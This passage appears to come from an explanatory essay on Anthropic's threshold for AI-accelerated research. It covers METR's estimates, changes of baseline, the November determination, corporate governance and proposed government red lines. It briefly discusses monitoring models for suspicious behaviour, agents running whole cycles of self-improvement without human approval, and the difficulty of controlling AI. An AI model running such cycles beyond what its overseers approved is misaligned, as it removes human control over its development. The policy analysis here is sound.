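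Something with a 46% chance of being true is plausible but less likely than not, so METR's conclusion is compatible with most of the researchers leaning the other way. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling, but doesn't specify how sure the company must be of the doubling itself. Anthropic would have had to act in July if the policy applied whenever the company couldn't rule out a doubling, but could have waited if it applied only when a doubling was more likely than not.

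The definition of the baseline mattered even more. The February version of the policy compared progress with 2018–2024, while the July version uses the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. AI contributed little to the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so the July baseline is the faster pace that followed. If the pace before the acceleration is set to 1, the pace after it is 1.9. The threshold is then about 2.2 under the February baseline, which mostly covers the slower period, and 3.8 under the July baseline.

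On this scale, METR's estimate puts Anthropic's recent pace at about 3.6, far above the February threshold and just below the July one. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's figure covers the best models from any developer, and Anthropic's own history may differ. But a change of baseline could easily determine whether Anthropic's pace crosses a threshold.

The choice of indicator can also hide the progress that a monitor most needs to see. Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress by Mowshowitz's calculation in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic deliberately left out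 many general skills because the model was for internal work. Anthropic's threshold depends on overall capability, so a specialised research model could greatly speed up the company's work before the index showed it.

### The November determination

The day after METR published its findings, Cotra argued that they appeared to meet Anthropic's conditions and that the company had already crossed the threshold.

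Anthropic revised its position in the documents for its share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two judgments are consistent because the policy allows the company to act on an expectation.

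Acting on expectations makes sense when benchmark trends reveal an acceleration months late, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic had removed its forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment. Zinner notes that the filing also doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so an official who watched only those pages could have missed the determination.

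### Who decides, and what follows

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' AI already poses similar risks.

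Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share filing as putting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, at the core of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The people who decide whether AI has accelerated research dangerously therefore run a company that needs AI to accelerate research. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

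At the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and better testing of its safeguards. It would publish its progress in risk reports, with outside review.

Anthropic treats the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. These include protecting models from theft by the most capable states and preventing even a malicious chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Under Davidson's proposal, by contrast, a company would pause until such protections were in place.

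Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a model beyond the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It would then delay as needed until there was a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. This promise will rarely apply in a close race. OpenAI's "High" rating came in the same month as Anthropic's determination, so Anthropic was unlikely to have clear evidence of a safe lead.

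Crossing the threshold can also require Anthropic to show outsiders more. If a risk report covers a model beyond the threshold and Anthropic heavily redacts the public version, it must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. But the requirement to share the report applies only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's November determination was about models it expected to have later. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

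In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz doesn't expect frontier developers to follow their thresholds to the letter. He expects a company to change or get round a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing one. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they seem mistaken, since committing in advance is meant to prevent convenient exceptions.

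### Concrete lines and the risk behind them

Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from companies and universities in 2025. Almost all favoured more transparency, but they were split on whether regulators should set red lines. Some objected that a red line concrete enough for anyone to check may have little to do with the risk it is supposed to represent.

A rule that halted development once AI wrote 80% of a company's code would have stopped Anthropic by May 2026. The rule would have been easy to enforce, but the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the speed of research. The pace of progress is more directly related to the danger, but Anthropic and METR couldn't tell whether it had doubled, even with years of internal scores between them.

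In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson tries to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. How the work is arranged therefore matters as well as how capable the model is. Suppose two companies use the same model for research. In one, agents propose changes to the training code, and researchers test them and choose which to adopt. In the other, agents choose the changes, train a successor and put it to work on the next round. The model would get the same test scores at both companies, even though only the second has agents running the whole cycle of improvement.

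A rule about what AI agents may do without approval could be more precise than one about the pace of development, since examiners can check a company's permission lists and logs. But it would miss different cases. A company that requires approval might move as fast as one that doesn't if its researchers approved everything the agents proposed.

### Red lines for governments

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, scientists proposed a red line under which AI systems could copy or improve themselves only if people explicitly approved and helped. It is hard to decide what counts as approval. A manager who starts a month of automated research with one click has approved it in some sense, but she may have no idea what the agents will change.

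*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends what developers should do once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, protect important software from theft, and report potentially catastrophic risks to their governments.

The reporting duty depends on risk rather than the pace of research. Anthropic judged the risk from its July models to be low, so it might have had nothing to disclose even if its research had doubled in speed. A duty to report acceleration itself would cover that case.

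In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow frontier development together, with checkpoints tied to AI capability. Anthropic expects its figures on research automation and compute to change if developers coordinate this way. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's share filing commits it to hosting outside evaluators, but not to slowing down alone.

If checkpoints applied to every leading developer, each would have less reason to fear that pausing would let a rival take the lead. Each would also need proof that the others had stopped, and the technology for verifying that is far from ready. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* strongly supports the company's warning but criticizes Anthropic for understating how hard AI will be to control.

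The strictest US proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait. The precursor traits provide a safety margin, since they would make a system illegal before it became superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the margin is wide enough to cover systems people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

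### The case against acting on thresholds

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that governments should mandate standards in this area. Anthropic's experience partly supports his view. The company replaced its threshold in February 2026, had to clarify it in April, and by July was using a different baseline. A law passed in February with the same wording might have halted development at a level that the company's experts soon considered wrong.

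Letting companies word the thresholds is an equally serious problem, because a company can change a threshold as it gets close to reaching it. Legislators could reduce both problems by setting companies' duties in law, such as reporting an acceleration and admitting examiners, and letting a regulator update the measurements that trigger those duties. The regulator would still need to understand the measurements at least as well as the companies do.

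Salvaggio's doubts about the concept of recursive self-improvement are a particular problem for a ban. If the "self" that improves is a whole company of people, models and machines, a court would have to decide which part of its ordinary work was illegal. His objection has less force against a threshold based on speed, because a company can measure faster progress without settling what the "self" is. Davidson notes that many of his protective measures may be needed even if AI isn't causing the faster progress, and he would have companies pause at least temporarily while they find out whether it is.

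Another objection is that a mistaken pause would do harm, especially when the estimate is as uncertain as Anthropic's was in July. Smaller responses at lower thresholds would help. With an estimate of 1.97 and a standard error of 0.33, the chance that the true pace is above 1.5 is about 92%, above 2 about 46%, and above 3 about 0.1%. A government could require monthly reports at 1.5, outside examiners at 2 and a pause at 3. It could then require the reports with some confidence, and an error of 0.03 in the estimate would affect only when the examiners arrived. Anthropic notes in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which leaves room for such a scheme.
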